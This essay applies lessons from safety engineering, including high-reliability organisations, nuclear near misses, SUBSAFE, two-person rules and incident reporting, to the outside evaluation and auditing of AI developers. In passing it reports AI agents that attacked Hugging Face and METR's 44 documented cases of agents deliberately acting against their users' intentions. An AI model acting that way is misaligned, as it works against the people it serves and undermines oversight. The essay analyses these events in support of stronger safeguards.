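If Perrow is right, organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems should have serious accidents sooner or later. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers thought they had found exceptions, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credited the good safety records to leaders who made both safety and performance top priorities, constant learning from incidents and simulations, plenty of backup, and staff at every level who could act on a problem. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

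*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that these systems are not the kind Perrow meant. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the contact between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. A carrier's officers can delay flights or divert aircraft in peacetime. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled. The people who run them also "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", as La Porte and Paula Consolini put it. That was not true of the space shuttle, which flew with waivers on more than 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 most critical components.

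The definition of high reliability is also too generous. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if there were tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed catastrophically but didn't. An airport with 1,000 flights a day could have a fatal collision every month and still qualify.

Dulac and colleagues have less support for their suggestion that carriers become less reliable in combat. They found no accident statistics, and one of their two examples, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier. Their point about coupling is much stronger and also encouraging. If air traffic control is safe because its designers built in slack, designers of other systems may be able to do the same.

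### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the high-reliability view against Perrow's by studying America's nuclear forces. They had strict discipline, constant training, many backups and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. If the high-reliability view were right, they should have had an excellent safety record. Sagan found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's view better.

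During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm, which set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

Another near miss came from a backup for a warning system. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether silence from the base meant an attack. In January 1968, the bomber on that duty caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost both the radar and the bomber, as they would in a real attack.

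None of these events led to war, so a defender of the high-reliability view can reply that the remaining safeguards held. Sagan was also searching for near misses, so we can't estimate the odds of an accidental war from his cases. But they show that discipline and backups failed to prevent dangerous, unplanned interactions. Many of the records stayed secret for years, which made the forces look more reliable than they were.

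### Leveson's criticism of both sides

Nancy Leveson, one of the three MIT engineers, thinks both schools rely too heavily on redundancy to improve safety. Perrow was right that redundancy can backfire. The partial melt at Fermi 1 began when a piece of metal added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant. But designers can also improve safety by removing a hazard, simplifying the system, adding slack, or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong one. They don't have to foresee every accident either, because some protections, such as lifeboats, help whatever the cause.

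Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can fail even when every part is reliable. Engineers think the Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software, working as designed, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and a second copy of the software would have done the same.

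Her method, described in *System safety* (2018), therefore focuses on enforcing limits on a system's behaviour instead of only preventing parts from failing. For the lander, an engineer might start with the rule that the engines must keep running until touchdown, then look for everything that could break that rule. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the rule first.

After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox made its reactors safer by changing them to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they depended less on the relief valve. The change cost money because the original design had let the reactor keep running through a turbine fault.

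Perrow was open to such changes. The closing passage of his book *Normal Accidents*, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, recommends redesigning some systems, regulating others, and abandoning those beyond human capabilities. He and Leveson disagree mainly about how many systems should be abandoned.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed, seawater short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system for emptying the ballast tanks. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some acoustic experts doubt the leak, because recordings of the sinking did not pick it up.

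The shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints during Thresher's last refit, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Of those, 14% were substandard. If the other joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 bad ones.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. A programme manager handles cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the standards and rules on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Each can stop a submarine's certification until somebody resolves the problem. The Navy will not certify a submarine without signed records of materials, welds and tests, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and bring the submarine back to the surface.

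The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the deaths at 454. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Cox's descriptions of the accidents suggest that SUBSAFE accounts for only part of the improvement.

| Cause | Lost 1915–1963 | Lost since |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or ramming | 7 | 0 |
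| Flooding or hull failure, including Thresher | 5 | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 | 1 |
| Running aground | 1 | 0 |
| Fire and battery explosion | 1 | 0 |

Collisions sank seven submarines before 1963 and none afterwards, although SUBSAFE does little to prevent collisions. Better navigation, fewer wartime mistakes and stronger vessels probably help explain the change. Floods had also become rarer before SUBSAFE. Of the five submarines lost to flooding or hull failure, only Thresher sank after 1941. If that rate of one loss in 22 years had continued without a new programme, the Navy would still have had about an 8% chance of losing no submarines to flooding or hull failure in the 55 years to 2018.

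The loss of Scorpion adds to the uncertainty, because Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it, while NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, says the cause is unknown. SUBSAFE probably made flooding less likely, because it requires somebody to deal with bad joints before a submarine sails. Comparing the share of bad joints before and after SUBSAFE would be a better test than counting sunken submarines.

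The programme has had its own failures. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and staff who treated requirements as goals. The required evidence can also be false. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the metallurgy director at the Navy's leading supplier of submarine castings faked test results to hide failures. Press Herald reports that she did this from 1985 to 2017, for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. Throughout that time, the Navy's checks depended on the supplier's laboratory for information. The Navy then spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, according to Fox News' *Washington woman who falsified test results on Navy sub parts*.

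### A second person

The two-person rule protects against a lone mistake or a lone saboteur if the second person understands the task and can stop it. American missile crews turn two launch keys that are too far apart for one officer to reach. Nobody can measure how many unauthorised launches the rule has prevented, because the expected number without it may be well below one. The rule also doubles the staff for a task, and both people can skip the same check. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several people failed to make the required inspections, and the bomber flew the missiles to Louisiana.

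Airlines tried a version of the two-person rule after Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in whenever a pilot left.

In 2016, the agency let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule the next year. Critics had pointed out that each swap kept the secure door open for longer, and that a flight attendant might not recognise a dangerous action in time. The absence of deliberate crashes while the rule was in force doesn't show whether it worked. If pilots deliberately crash an airliner once every five years on average worldwide, there is a 67% chance of going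 two years without such a crash even if the rule does nothing.

### Training juniors to speak up

A second person is of little use if he is afraid to contradict the first. In 1977, a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane had cleared the runway, but the captain dismissed the question, and the collision killed 583 people. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge a captain and captains to listen.

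Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the studies could not establish that it prevented accidents. Flying was becoming safer for many other reasons at the time.

Hospitals provide better evidence, because deaths after surgery are common enough to count. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that had introduced similar training for surgical teams. Deaths fell by 18% at 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at 34 that had not yet had the training. But the trained hospitals had started with a higher death rate, and both groups ended at about 14 deaths per 1,000 operations, so some of the trained hospitals' larger fall may be a return to normal. The programme also included briefings and checklists, so it is hard to attribute the improvement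 to speaking up alone.

Surgical checklists show how an effect can shrink when a method spreads. In a 2009 trial at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons started using a checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect might have been smaller because staff ticked boxes without talking to each other, but Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, so they had fewer deaths to prevent.

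### Confidential reports and independent investigators

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a landing clearance, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but not other airlines.

Pilots can now report such near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA can't punish airlines or pilots, and it removes details that identify the reporter. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. Voluntary reports can reveal a new hazard, but they can't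 show whether it is becoming more common, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report.

The NTSB is similarly separate from the regulator, the FAA. It can demand evidence after a crash but can only recommend changes, which the FAA can ignore. Investigators who don't set the rules have less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes. Fatal accidents became much rarer while both systems were operating. As with delegated certification, though, other improvements may explain the decline, and there is no comparison group.

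### What AI developers have adopted

The pledges of September 2026 mostly involve letting outsiders in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside a company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face during development, and they also miss the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

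Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine. It is also working with Accenture, a consultancy, which it will pay directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

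METR's difficulty is more likely to be the size of the task. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who objected that six people cannot audit a whole AI developer. If 600 employees each produced two relevant pages a day, each of the six would have to read 200 pages a day. The team will have to sample, as SUBSAFE's auditors do, but the Navy requires records that SUBSAFE's auditors can sample from.

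OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear could limit what evaluators learn even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

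The White House accord covers more companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a one-page commitment to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits or evaluations. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that a committee of each company's board should review the audits and enforce repairs, but that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

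METR also wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Investigators would rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for the source of the behaviour. This could take weeks or months, compared with six days for the analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. METR needs the developer's permission to investigate, unlike the NTSB.

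Legislators have made more progress on incident reporting than on audits. Wei and Heim list California as the only American state that had an incident-reporting law for general-purpose AI by November 2025. That law, SB 53, does not require outside audits. An earlier California bill would have required them every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A narrower audit law in New York City has had discouraging results. Since 2023, employers there who use software to screen job applicants have had to publish the results of an outside audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without a report broke it.

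| Arrangement | Who pays | What outsiders see | Who can stop work | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits may use their own funds | Employee-like access for METR | Anthropic | Under way since October |
| Assessors at OpenAI | No settled industry rule | Less than employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz | OpenAI | First phase agreed |
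| Auditors under the accord | The company that hires them | Whether internal controls work | The company, including its board | Hiring due by 31 December |
| METR's root-cause investigations | No settled industry rule | Whatever the developer allows | The developer | A proposal, with some voluntary reviews |
| California's SB 53 | Developers pay to comply; the state runs the reporting system | The state receives reports of certain incidents | The developer; the state can seek fines | In force |

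None of the outsiders in the table can hold up work until a problem is resolved, as SUBSAFE's safety office can. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into stopping, but it publishes after the assessment, when a dangerous test may already be over.

### Would it become ritual?

Even the power to stop work might achieve little if nobody knows what to look for. Aircraft carrier crews repeat well-understood tasks and soon learn of their mistakes. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* therefore doubts that their methods suit AI research, where feedback is slower. The essay cites a hospital that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years, but it is sceptical of the figure, and hospitals, like carrier crews, get quick feedback.

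In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha also doubts that the AI industry can safely learn from its accidents, and warns that monitoring declines into periodic check-ins when organisations stop investing in it. An AI company could then collect signatures and audit reports without learning whether its models are safe.

This objection is a good one against certifying a model's intentions, which nobody yet knows how to inspect, but it is much weaker against certifying the equipment around the model. SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface. An AI developer could similarly limit certification to network connections, passwords, monitoring and shutdown. Engineers understand these well and get feedback on them in minutes. Staff can check the sandbox before each test and measure how long it takes to stop every running copy of a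 model.

Outside that boundary, people can still decide in advance what they would do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would state what event would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would use. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Without drills, these filings could easily become what Lee Clarke calls fantasy documents.

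A developer can find out whether its checks have become a formality by planting a fault without warning the staff, as airports do with their X-ray screeners. If everyone signs the form and the test goes ahead, they have, and the company has learned this from a fault it can remove.
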